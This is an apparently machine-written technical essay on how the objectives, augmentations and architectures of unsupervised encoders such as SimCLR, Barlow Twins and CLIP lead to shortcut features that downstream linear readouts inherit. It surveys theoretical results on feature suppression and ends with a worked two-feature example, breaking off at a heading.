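# How the inductive biases of unsupervised learners produce shortcut features, and what this does to downstream models

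## What a model learns when nobody labels the data

In unsupervised learning, a model trains on data that have no labels for the task it will later serve. A supervised image classifier trains on photographs that people have labeled with the right answers, such as "tench" or "garbage truck". An unsupervised model trains on the photographs alone, or on photographs plus whatever text already surrounds them on the web. In its broad sense, the term includes self-supervised learning, where a program creates the training task from the data, and anomaly detection, where a model trains on normal examples and then flags examples that differ from them.

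Developers value these models mostly because they can reuse them. Training yields an encoder, a function $\Phi$ that turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers $\Phi(x)$, the representation of that input. Somebody with a small labelled dataset and a particular question can then leave the encoder frozen and fit a linear classifier on top of it:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\Phi(x) + \theta$$

The sign of $f(x)$ determines which of the two classes the classifier predicts. The labelled data determine only the weights $w$ and the offset $\theta$. Such a classifier is called a linear readout, and any number of readouts can share one encoder. A hospital might fit one readout for pneumonia and another for fractures without changing $\Phi$.

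If two inputs have the same representation, every readout gives them the same output, however many labels went into fitting it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, bring out a further dependence by rewriting the formula. For a linear support vector machine, a common way of fitting $w$, the readout equals

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x_i) + \theta$$

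where the $x_i$ are the labelled training examples and the $\alpha_i$ are weights. The readout scores a new image by adding up its similarities to old ones, and the encoder settled what counts as similar before anyone had posed the downstream question.

### Five training tasks

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, which learns by matching. It takes a batch of $N$ photographs and makes two altered copies, or views, of each one by random augmentations: a crop, a colour distortion, a blur. The encoder turns every view into a representation, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the representation into a shorter vector $z$. For a view $i$ whose partner is $j$, the loss is

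$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ a constant. This is a form of InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, and it is low when the partner stands out from all the other views in the batch. With 8,192 photographs in a batch there are 16,382 wrong candidates for each pair. After training, developers throw the projection head away and keep the encoder. No class name enters at any point, so two photographs of the same species of fish form a wrong pair just as a fish and a truck do.

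Barlow Twins starts from the same sort of views but does without wrong candidates. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute a matrix $C$ whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across a batch, between component $i$ of the output for one view and component $j$ of the output for the other. They then minimise

$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum falls as each component agrees more closely across the two views of an image, and the second falls as different components carry more distinct information. Removing the second sum lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a linear readout from 71.4% to 57.3%. The training again uses no labels, and it requires only that information survive the augmentations and not duplicate what another component already carries. One full training run took about 124 hours on 32 graphics processors, but the same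 frozen encoder could then be reused with separate linear classifiers for scenes, everyday objects and fine-grained species.

OpenAI's CLIP matches images with text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each batch holds 32,768 pairs, and training raises the similarity of each image to its own text while lowering its similarity to the other texts in the batch. The only augmentation is a random crop. Whether this counts as unsupervised is partly a matter of taste. Radford and colleagues note that four earlier papers on learning from images and text each used a different label for their methods: unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. CLIP trains on human-written text but isn't given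 a list of the classes that a later user will care about. If a caption names a brand or a person, the logo or the face becomes useful for the match, whatever else is in the picture.

An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, which is difficult because the data must pass through a bottleneck. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) describes the bottleneck as a layer with fewer nodes than the input has. The layers up to the bottleneck form the encoder, the rest form the decoder, and training minimises the difference between input and output. If that difference is measured as squared error on pixels, a large patch of sky can contribute more to the error than a small fish. A linear autoencoder with one bottleneck node keeps the direction along which the data vary most, the first principal component. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear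 autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates the proof of this for any data distribution. It also adds a second, hidden direction to artificial data and shows that, in a broad class of settings, the linear autoencoder recovers nothing of it. More data would not help, because the result holds for the true distribution as well as for a sample.

Distance-based anomaly detectors are simpler still. In a factory, defects are rare and varied, so engineers collect images of good products and measure how far a new image lies from them. D2Neighbors, a model that Kauffmann and colleagues built for their study, gives an image $x$ the score

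$$o(x) = \mathrm{softmin}_j\,\|x-u_j\|^2$$

where the $u_j$ are the stored good images and softmin is a smooth version of the minimum. A threshold on the score turns it into a defect alarm, and that threshold is the downstream model. PatchCore, a more elaborate detector, measures distances between features of small image patches, which it takes from a pretrained network, and scores the image by its most unusual patch. An autoencoder can do the same job if one takes the reconstruction error as the score, as Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, explain. None of these detectors needs an example of a defect to build its score. Each one counts as abnormal whatever its distance happens to measure.

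### Where the preferences come from

These tasks can be solved in many ways. An encoder could match two views of a fishing photograph by the fish or by the angler's jacket, and the loss may be equally low either way. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner settle on one solution over others that fit its training objective equally well. A learner "prefers" a feature if training tends to produce a solution that uses it.

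The bias has four sources: the objective, the augmentations, the architecture and the optimiser. The objective fits the definition only loosely, since it can't break a tie between solutions that it scores the same. It still counts as a source because the developer of a fish classifier could have started from any of the tasks above, and choosing between reconstructing pixels and matching captions greatly affects which features lower the loss.

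The choice of augmentations affects which shortcuts a model can use. Most random crops of one photograph share its colours, and Chen and colleagues show that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell photographs apart. They conjecture that SimCLR, if trained with random crops alone, would match views by colour and learn little about objects. Their measurements are consistent with this but don't prove it. With a single augmentation, the model could identify the right pairs almost perfectly and still learn a poor representation. Raising the strength of the colour distortion from one eighth to full increased the ImageNet accuracy of a linear readout from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the same change reduced a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. Success at the training task is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has learned a good representation.

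*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tests the effect of architecture in a supervised experiment. Each training image is a collage of two tiles, one from MNIST (handwritten digits) and one from CIFAR (small colour photographs), and either tile alone predicts the label. A network with the usual activation function, ReLU, was prone to shortcut learning. Changing the activation function but not the data shifted the network's reliance towards one tile or the other. Even with an activation function tuned for CIFAR, accuracy on that tile stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous CIFAR data, which the paper attributes to training dynamics. The optimiser matters here because gradient descent learns some features before others, and once the early ones have reduced the loss, there is little pressure to learn the rest.

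*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a slightly different list: architecture, loss function, optimisation and training data. Leaving data off the list makes it possible to ask whether the learner or the data matters more. Augmentations are hard to assign to either side, because they change the images that reach the encoder but the developer chooses them.

### Right for the wrong reason

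A core feature is a property of the input that the downstream task is about, such as the fish in a picture of a fish. A shortcut feature is a property that correlates with the right answer in the available data but stops correlating with it when conditions change. Researchers call it a Clever Hans effect when a model gets the right answer by relying on a shortcut feature. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's posture and expression.

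The best-known example of a machine learning a shortcut comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined two supervised classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy. One, built on an older technique called Fisher vectors, relied mostly on the lower left corner of certain horse pictures, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" output considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse". The other classifier, a deep neural network, responded to the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its output.

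The deep network had trained on other images beforehand, so the comparison varies both the learner and the data and does not show which made the difference. The deep network used shortcuts too, recognising aeroplanes partly by the uniform blue padding at the edges of the pictures.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, traces such correlations to the data. Some hold in the world, as with waterbirds, which people mostly photograph against water. Others come from how the sample was collected, as with the horse tags. The survey also notes that the task determines which features are relevant. If the task were to identify habitat, the water would be the core feature and the bird the distraction. This matters more for unsupervised learning than for the supervised cases the survey mostly covers. While an encoder is training, there is no downstream task,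 so no feature is yet a core feature or a shortcut. A component of $\Phi$ that responds to people is useful to a readout that counts pedestrians but can mislead one that identifies fish.

### When the data change

A shortcut does no visible harm until something changes. Dataset shift is any difference between the data that developers built a model on and the data it meets in use: a new scanner, a new camera, a different way of shrinking images. Subgroup reweighting is a narrower kind of change, in which the shares of the subgroups move while each subgroup stays as it was. Its effect is plain arithmetic. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data and the model has error rate $e_g$ on it, then

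$$\text{overall error} = \sum_g p_g\,e_g$$

Suppose a fish classifier's test set is 80% photographs of anglers holding their catch and 20% photographs of fish in open water, and its error is 5% on the first group and 40% on the second. The overall error is $0.8\times5\% + 0.2\times40\% = 12\%$. If a marine biologist then uses the classifier on a collection with the shares reversed, the overall error rises to $0.2\times5\% + 0.8\times40\% = 33\%$, although the model and its error on each group are unchanged. The same arithmetic explains how an X-ray classifier in Kauffmann and colleagues could wrongly flag 40% of 25 healthy cases from one source and none of 45 from another, yet have an overall false-positive rate of 14%.

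Reweighting alone can never push the overall error above that of the worst group, which is why many researchers report worst-group accuracy next to the average. Other kinds of dataset shift have no such limit because they change the $e_g$ themselves. A drop in accuracy under reweighting shows that performance is uneven, but attributing it to a shortcut takes further evidence, because a group can have a high error for other reasons. Fish in murky water, for example, may simply be hard to recognise. It is still often reasonable to suspect a shortcut, since *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the examples without the shortcut tend to be the under-represented ones.

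### A claim in two parts

Kauffmann and colleagues argue in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025; preprint 2024) that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models "arise less from the data and more from inductive biases". They had already argued this for anomaly detectors in a 2020 paper, saying that the detectors' structure keeps them from picking up the relevant features even when data are plentiful. In the 2025 article, they also argue that downstream models inherit the flaw. BIFOLD, the Berlin machine-learning institute to which several of them belong, says in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that widely reused encoders such as CLIP become "a single point of failure".

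An encoder can rely on a feature such as a copyright tag only if the tag appears in its training images and the learner picks it up, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage the data and the learner each contributed. The claim that shortcuts depend more on the learner than on the data can instead be tested by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If the claim is right, changing the objective or the augmentations should change which feature the encoder relies on, and cleaning or enlarging the data should change it less. Comparing published models only partly provides this test. SimCLR and Barlow Twins were both trained on ImageNet, so a difference between them points to the learner, but CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, so a difference between CLIP and the other two could come from either the data or the learner.

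For the second part, an accurate readout that later fails is not enough evidence, because the labelled data may contain its own shortcut, which a classifier may learn even when the encoder has kept the core feature. Showing inheritance requires finding the reliance on the shortcut in the representation before a readout is fitted, and showing that changing the encoder while holding the labelled data fixed changes the failures. Refitting the readout on labelled data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer helps identify what kind of flaw is inherited. If accuracy recovers, the representation already contained the core feature, but the original readout put its weight elsewhere. If accuracy doesn't recover even with plenty of such data, the encoder has probably suppressed the core feature, at least in any form that a linear readout can use, and any linear readout built on that encoder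 has the same problem.

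## Why the training loss does not settle which features are learned

Many encoders reach the same minimum of a contrastive loss while encoding quite different information about the input, so something other than the loss must determine which one training produces. The architecture and the optimiser can therefore affect which features are learned, as well as how close training comes to the minimum.

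### What it takes to reach the minimum

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, use a general form of the SimCLR loss. Let $\psi(x)$ be the vector that enters the loss (the projection head's output in SimCLR), scaled to unit length so that it lies on a sphere. Let $x$ and $x^+$ be two views of one input, and let $x^-$, a negative, be a view of another input. Let $\mathcal{L}_m(\psi)$ be the average InfoNCE loss with $m$ negatives per pair $(x, x^+)$.

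As $m$ grows, the sum in the denominator of the loss approaches $m$ times the average of its terms. For vectors of length one, $\psi(x)\cdot\psi(x^+)=1-\tfrac12\|\psi(x)-\psi(x^+)\|^2$, and the loss splits into two parts:

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\{\mathcal{L}_m(\psi)-\log m\}=\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\psi(x)-\psi(x^+)\|^2+\mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}e^{\psi(x^+)\cdot\psi(x^-)/\tau}-\frac1\tau$$

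(Robinson and colleagues print a different constant, which does not change which encoders are best.) The squared distance is the alignment term. It is zero when both views of every input map to the same point. The logarithm is the spread term, which rises when different inputs map to points close together. Wang and Isola had proved that only the uniform distribution over the sphere minimises the spread term.

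Suppose the sphere is a circle and $\tau=0.5$. An encoder that sends every input to one point has perfect alignment but a spread term of $1/\tau=2$. Distributing the inputs evenly around the circle lowers the spread term to its minimum, about 0.82. So an encoder is optimal if its outputs do not change under augmentation and are spread evenly over the sphere. Neither condition depends on what a position on the sphere represents.

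### Suppressed and distinguished features

To say precisely what an encoder has left out, Robinson and colleagues assume that nature draws a set of features $z^1,\dots,z^n$ independently of each other and turns them into an input $x$, with no two combinations giving the same input. They then define two terms:

- $\psi$ *suppresses* feature $j$ if the distribution of $\psi(x)$ over all inputs with $z^j=a$ is the same for every value $a$.
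- $\psi$ *distinguishes* feature $j$ if, for any two different values of $z^j$, the outputs fall in regions of the sphere that don't overlap.

If $\psi$ suppresses a feature, its output is statistically independent of that feature, so no readout of $\psi(x)$ can predict the feature better than guessing, no matter how many labels it is trained on. Suppressing and distinguishing a feature are extremes, and an encoder can fall between them. For example, an encoder that maps red fish and orange fish to partly overlapping regions neither suppresses nor distinguishes colour.

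Their Proposition 1 assumes that each feature is uniformly distributed on a sphere of the same dimension as the output sphere. Under this assumption, for any feature there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both minimize the limiting loss.

In a simple example, each picture shows an object whose colour is a hue on the colour wheel and whose shape is a point on a loop that morphs from a disc through a square and a star back to the disc. Both features are angles, uniformly distributed and independent of each other. The augmentations shift the object slightly within the frame and change neither feature. Suppose $\psi(x)$ is the hue, as a point on a circle. Two views of one picture have the same hue, so the alignment term is zero, and the hues are evenly spread, so with $\tau=0.5$ the spread term is 0.82, which gives the minimum loss. If $\psi(x)$ is the shape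 angle instead, the loss is the same, by the same reasoning. The colour encoder suppresses shape, because all hues are equally common among pictures of any one shape, and the shape encoder likewise suppresses colour.

An encoder that outputs the sum of the two angles is also unaffected by the augmentations and covers the circle evenly, so it reaches the same minimum. Yet its output would be useful for almost no downstream task. It suppresses both colour and shape, because knowing either angle alone does not narrow down the sum.

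The general proof follows the same steps. It assumes infinitely many negatives and augmentations that never produce the same view from two different inputs, so that some function can recover the features from any view. It allows $\psi$ to be any measurable function. Two of the other assumptions are more doubtful. Independence rules out the correlations that make a feature a shortcut. If most tench in the data appear with an angler, for example, an encoder that records only the angler still carries some information about the fish. The output sphere in the proposition also has the same dimension as a single feature, whereas real encoders output far more numbers than are needed to specify a hue. In addition, the loss constrains only the projection head's output, so the representation that developers keep may still contain information the head discarded.

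Robinson and colleagues conclude that the possibility of suppression is "built into" the loss. Their Proposition 1 proves that some optimal encoders suppress features, but it doesn't show how often training ends at one of them. They used experiments with planted features to study that.

### When every candidate shares a feature

Their Proposition 2 is a stronger kind of result because it covers all minimisers. Suppose the positive pair and all its negatives share the same value of some feature, although that value may change from batch to batch. Under the same assumptions about uniform features, every encoder that minimises the limiting loss suppresses that feature.

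Suppose the shared value is the shape "star". Among star-shaped objects, the loss is lowest only if the outputs cover the sphere evenly, and the same is true for discs and squares. The outputs therefore have the same even distribution whatever the shape, which is what it means to suppress shape. Some other feature has to vary, or the outputs could not spread out. In general, the model doesn't learn a feature that doesn't help it pick out the right partner.

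This suggests a way to steer an encoder. If every batch of X-rays came from one hospital, the hospital's markings would be useless for matching views, and an encoder that minimized the loss would suppress them. But the proposition applies to core features as well as shortcut features, so if every batch contained a single species of fish, the encoder would suppress species.

Robinson and colleagues use the result to explain a trade-off. If an encoder relies on colour, its hard negatives are the ones whose colour matches that of the positive pair. Concentrating training on hard negatives, or lowering $\tau$, which has a similar effect, therefore brings training closer to the situation in Proposition 2 with colour held constant. The encoder then has to learn shape or texture, but training also does less to preserve colour.

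### Local minima or the loss itself

In an earlier paper, *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) attributed the problem to optimisation. They observe that an encoder with very few output dimensions must lose information about an image, even if it minimises the loss. They then pad the encoder's output with zeros to reach a higher dimension, which they call lifting. Padding doesn't change the inner products, so the loss stays the same. The new gradient is the old one padded with zeros, so if it was zero before, it still is. The padded encoder is therefore a stationary point of the high-dimensional problem, although it holds no more information than the original.

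Li and colleagues go on to claim that contrastive learning has many local minima of this kind, but their theorem is weaker. It starts from a low-dimensional global minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and concludes that the padded version is "a saddle point or a local minimum". (These directions must exclude rotating all the outputs together, which never changes the loss.) The difference matters because small changes can still lower the loss at a saddle point. In the simplest case, the images are spaced evenly around a circle, with both views of each image at the same spot, and the circle becomes the equator of a sphere. This is a saddle point, because moving alternate images slightly north and south lowers the loss by reducing the crowding between images while keeping the views of each image together.

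A saddle point can still delay training if escaping it would barely lower the loss, and Li and colleagues argue that it would barely do so. They plot the lowest achievable loss against the number of output dimensions and find that the curve is nearly flat beyond 200. However, their example of too few dimensions to hold the information in an image is fewer than 100. A solution that loses information because it has too few dimensions may therefore be on the part of the curve that is still falling, where escaping would lower the loss more.

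Both accounts can be true, since a loss may have suppressing encoders at its global minimum and at poor stationary points. If local minima were the main problem, an optimiser that reached a lower loss should generally recover the missing features, but if suppression is also possible at the global minimum, a lower loss does not guarantee their recovery. Robinson and colleagues report that lower loss went with higher readout error for some features in their experiments, which is hard to explain by local minima alone. Neither proof covers the path an optimiser takes from its starting point to where it stops, so we can't use either to predict which features a given training run will keep.

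### Holding the loss fixed and changing the architecture

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) criticises earlier theorems that bound the error of a linear readout using the augmentations, the value of the contrastive loss and the number of output dimensions. These bounds don't include the architecture or the optimiser. If such a bound were enough to predict how useful an encoder is, two encoders with equal loss under the same augmentations should be about equally useful.

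Their counterexample uses inputs with $D$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. The downstream label depends only on the first $k$ coordinates. An augmentation leaves those alone and multiplies all the others by a random number between 0 and 1. This looks ideal, since the augmentation disturbs only what is irrelevant to the task. But shrinking a number towards zero leaves its sign intact, and an encoder that can compute signs can recover the irrelevant coordinates perfectly from any view. It may then match views by those coordinates and ignore the rest. Saunshi and colleagues obtained these results:

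| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Readout accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal encoder that suits the task | 4.939 | 100% |
| An optimal encoder that doesn't | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network, trained with the Adam optimiser | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder had the worst loss of the five and nearly the best accuracy. Because it can't compute signs, the features it gets from the shrunken coordinates are unstable across views, and using them worsens alignment. The two rows for the two-layer network differ only in the training procedure. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, left the loss almost unchanged and raised accuracy by 15 points, although accuracy varied by four or five points between runs. Results on minimum-norm solutions are relevant to why a preference for small weights should change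 which features a network uses.

Saunshi and colleagues then show that the problem isn't peculiar to this example. Call augmentations disjoint if no view could have come from two different inputs. Suppose there are $N$ inputs, split evenly between two classes, and the output dimension $d$ is small compared with $N$. Then for any encoder there is another whose contrastive loss is no higher but whose best linear readout has an error of at least

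$$\frac12-O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log N}{N}}\right)$$

which is close to guessing. The proof shuffles the inputs. It keeps the same set of output points but changes which image goes to which point. The loss depends on how the points lie relative to each other, so the shuffle need not raise it, but fish and trucks are now scattered at random, and a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions can't separate $N$ randomly labelled points. A version for vectors of fixed length needs one more condition, that the same random recipe of crops and colour changes applies to every image.

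This lemma is more general than Proposition 1 because it requires neither infinitely many negatives nor features spread over spheres. It also describes a different failure. When an encoder suppresses a feature, its output contains no information about it. After a shuffle, each image can still have a distinct point, so a large enough lookup table could recover the class even though a linear readout fails.

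Standard augmentations seem close to disjoint. Working with one CIFAR-10 class at a time, Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of the class's 5,000 images a fresh augmented view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. Any explanation of why contrastive learning usually works therefore has to take the learner's inductive biases into account.

They also compared three architectures on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, a convolutional network; a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns which patches to relate; and MLP-Mixer, which mixes information within and between patches using fully connected layers. With the full set of SimCLR augmentations, all three gave similar results. The differences grew when the team removed random cropping and flipping, and were greatest when it added a few pseudorandom "hash pixels" to each image, which identify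 the image but reveal nothing about its class. The transformer and the Mixer then achieved a much lower contrastive loss than the ResNet, but their readouts did little better than guessing. The ResNet did not use the hash pixels, and it classified well even though its loss stayed far from the minimum. All these results come from unseen images, so overfitting doesn't explain them.

The objective, augmentations and images were the same here, and the architecture determined whether the encoder used the shortcut. That supports the view that shortcuts come from the learner. But the data also mattered. Without the hash pixels, and with the full augmentations, the transformer and the Mixer did about as well as the ResNet. Removing those pixels would therefore have fixed the two models as effectively as replacing them with the ResNet.

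The ResNet can reach bad solutions, but ordinary training does not lead to them. Saunshi and colleagues made a small change to the network and trained it adversarially, which produced an encoder with a low contrastive loss but poor downstream accuracy, even under the full augmentations.

Experiments on text gave similar results. The team used AG News, a set of news articles in four topics. A bag-of-words model, which averages word vectors and ignores word order, reached about 90% accuracy under all four augmentations they tried. A transformer trained on views with 30% of the words deleted reached a very low contrastive loss but still failed to classify the topics. When each view was the first or second half of an article, both the transformer and a recurrent network failed, but both succeeded when the whole article was allowed as a third kind of view. Saunshi and colleagues had no explanation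 for this improvement. Including the whole article makes views of different articles overlap less, which should have made the results worse according to the older theory.

### Why a weaker encoder can do better

*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) extends the linear example to a general theory, using a different loss that is close to that of Barlow Twins. It treats every possible view as a node in a graph, with stronger links between views that occur more often as a pair. A cluster is a group of views with few links to the outside. When augmentations are disjoint, each image's views form a separate cluster, so there are far more clusters than a small representation can tell apart.

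The way out is to count only clusters that the architecture can pick out. HaoChen and Ma call a set of clusters *minimal implementable* if some function in the architecture's repertoire outputs 1 on a given cluster and 0 elsewhere, but no function in the repertoire can split a cluster into well-separated parts. With $m$ such clusters, $m$ outputs and a downstream label that is constant on each cluster, the best linear readout has a squared error of at most

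$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ bounds the probability that the two views of a pair fall in different clusters, $\beta$ measures how hard it is for the architecture to split a cluster, and $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the shares of data in the largest and smallest clusters. A more flexible architecture can split clusters more easily, which lowers $\beta$ and weakens the guarantee.

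For a variant of the shrinking-coordinates example, they compare linear encoders with unrestricted ones exactly. Let $d$ be the number of coordinates and $s$ the number that the augmentation leaves alone, and let the label be the sign of one of those $s$. Any linear encoder with $s$ outputs that minimises the loss allows a readout with zero error. If the encoder can be any function, for every output size up to $2^{d-1}$ some minimiser leaves a squared error of at least 1, the same as always answering zero. With 20 coordinates, $2^{d-1}$ is 524,288. They prove a similar result for inputs in which a short informative patch can appear anywhere. A convolutional network needs $2^s$ outputs for a patch of length $s$, whereas a fully connected one can fail with any number below $d\times2^{s-1}$.

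It is harder to show that real networks are restricted in this way. HaoChen and Ma trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and estimated how cleanly each could divide the images into $m$ groups, with lower scores for cleaner divisions. For ResNet-101, the score rose from 0.053 at 10 groups to 0.459 at 300, and for the smaller ResNet-18 from 0.131 to 0.521. They read this as evidence that the networks can't form hundreds of well-separated clusters. But some rise is automatic, because dropping the worst outputs from a good 300-output solution leaves a smaller one that scores at least as well. They themselves call the test a crude surrogate. The theory also requires the number of outputs to match the number of clusters exactly, leaves out the optimiser, and doesn't cover InfoNCE.

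### When the augmentations leave something unchanged

According to *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026), whether an encoder can recover the whole structure behind the data, including which inputs are near each other, depends on how people choose positive pairs. The paper's *diversity condition* requires that almost any input can be randomly paired with a partner from every region of feature space that the data occupy. If partners can lie anywhere on the sphere of features, with nearby ones more likely according to a standard bell-shaped distribution, the condition holds and every encoder that minimises the limiting InfoNCE loss recovers the features up to a rotation or reflection.

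This is consistent with Proposition 1, where a minimiser could throw away colour or shape, because the two results assume different kinds of pairs. In Proposition 1, the augmentations never change a feature, so each partner has the same features as the original and the pairs contain no information about distance. Under the diversity condition, partners differ in every feature, and how often two inputs appear together indicates how close they are.

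Ordinary augmentations fall in between. They change some features and preserve others, so they usually violate the condition. Zaliaduonis and colleagues split the features into a part $u$ that stays fixed within a pair and a part $v$ that varies. They show that the map

$$h_\lambda(u,v)=\frac{(u,\lambda v)}{\|(u,\lambda v)\|}$$

with $\lambda$ slightly below 1, has a strictly lower loss than any rotation or reflection. Shrinking $v$ brings partners closer together, and for a small change that gain outweighs the cost in uneven spread. The split into alignment and spread implies something more drastic for an unrestricted encoder: it can drop $v$ altogether, scatter the inputs evenly according to $u$, and reach the absolute minimum. Features that the augmentations vary are therefore liable to disappear even though every image contains them. Strong colour distortion, which helped SimCLR recognise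 objects, would be a poor choice for somebody who later wants to sort fish by colour.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with three underlying coordinates and five ways of turning them into inputs. They measured recovery by $R^2$, the share of variation in the true coordinates that a linear fit to the encoder's output explains. When the condition held, a plain fully connected network scored at least 0.99 on all five. When they fixed one coordinate within each pair, the network's scores fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 on four of the five. On the fifth, its score averaged 0.72 but varied widely between runs. Encoders built to mirror the process that generated the inputs raised $R^2$ to between 0.88 and 1.00 in the four cases where such an encoder was available. This is an extreme inductive bias. It shows that the right architecture can make up for uninformative pairs,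 but designing one this way requires knowledge of the generating process that nobody has for photographs.

They also tried correcting the loss by drawing negatives that share $u$ with the positive pair. Faithful encoders then minimise the loss, but so do some unfaithful ones. With one fixed coordinate, an encoder that keeps the coordinate's size but loses its sign has exactly the same corrected loss as a faithful one. Such an encoder would recover two coordinates out of three, giving an $R^2$ of about 0.67. The fully connected network scored between 0.60 and 0.65, so it may have learned a similar encoder.

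On CIFAR-10, the same team compared a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a fully connected network, each with about 11 million parameters. The ResNet had the highest readout accuracy and the fully connected network the lowest under every set of augmentations, and the gap widened when they removed cropping. That fits the theory, but the true features behind CIFAR-10 images are unknown, so readout accuracy can't show whether any of the three networks recovered them.

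### The same restriction can help or harm

In each of these cases, the architecture helped because it could not use, or tended not to use, something that the task didn't need, so the benefit depends on the task. In HaoChen and Ma's example, the linear encoder uses all $s$ outputs for the $s$ coordinates that the augmentation leaves unchanged. If the label were instead the sign of one of the coordinates that the augmentation shrinks, a readout on the same encoder, with the same loss, would do no better than chance. An encoder able to compute signs might have kept that coordinate.

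Their convolutional network sums its responses over all positions, so it records which patch is present but not where it was. Discarding position helps with classifying objects but makes locating them impossible. The bag-of-words model does well at classifying news by topic partly because it can't represent word order, and for the same reason it gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identical representations. A ResNet's insensitivity to a few stray pixels would also be a drawback if the downstream task were to find a defect only a few pixels wide.

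## What makes a learner prefer one feature to another

When the encoder is linear and the features are independent, a few lines of algebra are enough to work out which feature gives the lower loss, and what might break a tie. The example below is invented for illustration, but the theorems discussed after it use the same quantities.

### Two features and one output

Suppose each photograph has two features, its object and its background, each a single number with mean zero. Augmentation leaves part of each number the same in both views of a photograph and redraws the rest at random for each view. For feature $j$, let $a_j$ be the variance of the shared part and $b_j$ the variance of the redrawn part. Both features have $a=1$. The object has $b=1$, since a crop or a rotation changes its appearance a lot, and the background has $b=0.25$. The encoder outputs one number, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$.

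The training objective is the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE that *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021) analyses. It is easier to solve because it contains only products and squares:

$$\mathcal{L}=-2\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x^+)]+\mathbb{E}[(f(x)f(x^-))^2]$$

The first term lowers the loss when two views of one photograph get similar outputs, and the second raises it when the outputs for unrelated photographs have large products. If the encoder uses only feature $j$, with weight $w$, the loss is $-2w^2a_j+w^4(a_j+b_j)^2$. The best weight satisfies $w^2=a_j/(a_j+b_j)^2$, which gives

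$$\mathcal{L}=-r_j^2,\qquad r_j=\frac{a_j}{a_j+b_j}$$

Here $r_j$ is the correlation between the feature's values in the two views. Mixing the features doesn't help, because a mixture behaves like a single feature whose $r$ is a weighted average of the two features' $r$ values.

The loss is $-0.25$ for the object ($r=0.5$) and $-0.64$ for the background ($r=0.8$), so the contrastive learner keeps the background. Both features have the same shared variance, and the learner keeps the background only because the augmentation changes it less. If the augmentation changed the background enough to raise its $b$ to 3, its $r$ would fall to 0.25 and the learner would keep the object.

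A linear autoencoder with one bottleneck unit, trained on the same views, keeps whichever feature has the larger total variance, $a+b$. That is 2 for the object and 1.25 for the background, so it keeps the object. Its loss makes no distinction between variance that two views share and variance that they don't. If the autoencoder instead had to predict one view from the other, keeping feature $j$ would reduce the error by $a_j^2/(a_j+b_j)$, and the preference would switch back to the background:

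| Objective, with one output | Quantity that decides | Object | Background | Feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral contrastive loss | $r^2$ | 0.25 | 0.64 | Background |
| Reconstructing the same view | $a+b$ | 2 | 1.25 | Object |
| Predicting the other view | $a^2/(a+b)$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | Background |

The numbers don't imply that autoencoders are better at keeping objects. In real photographs the background often has the larger variance.

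With a second output, the contrastive learner keeps both features and reaches a loss of $-0.89$, and the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly. The features compete here only because a single output doesn't have room for both.

### When the losses tie

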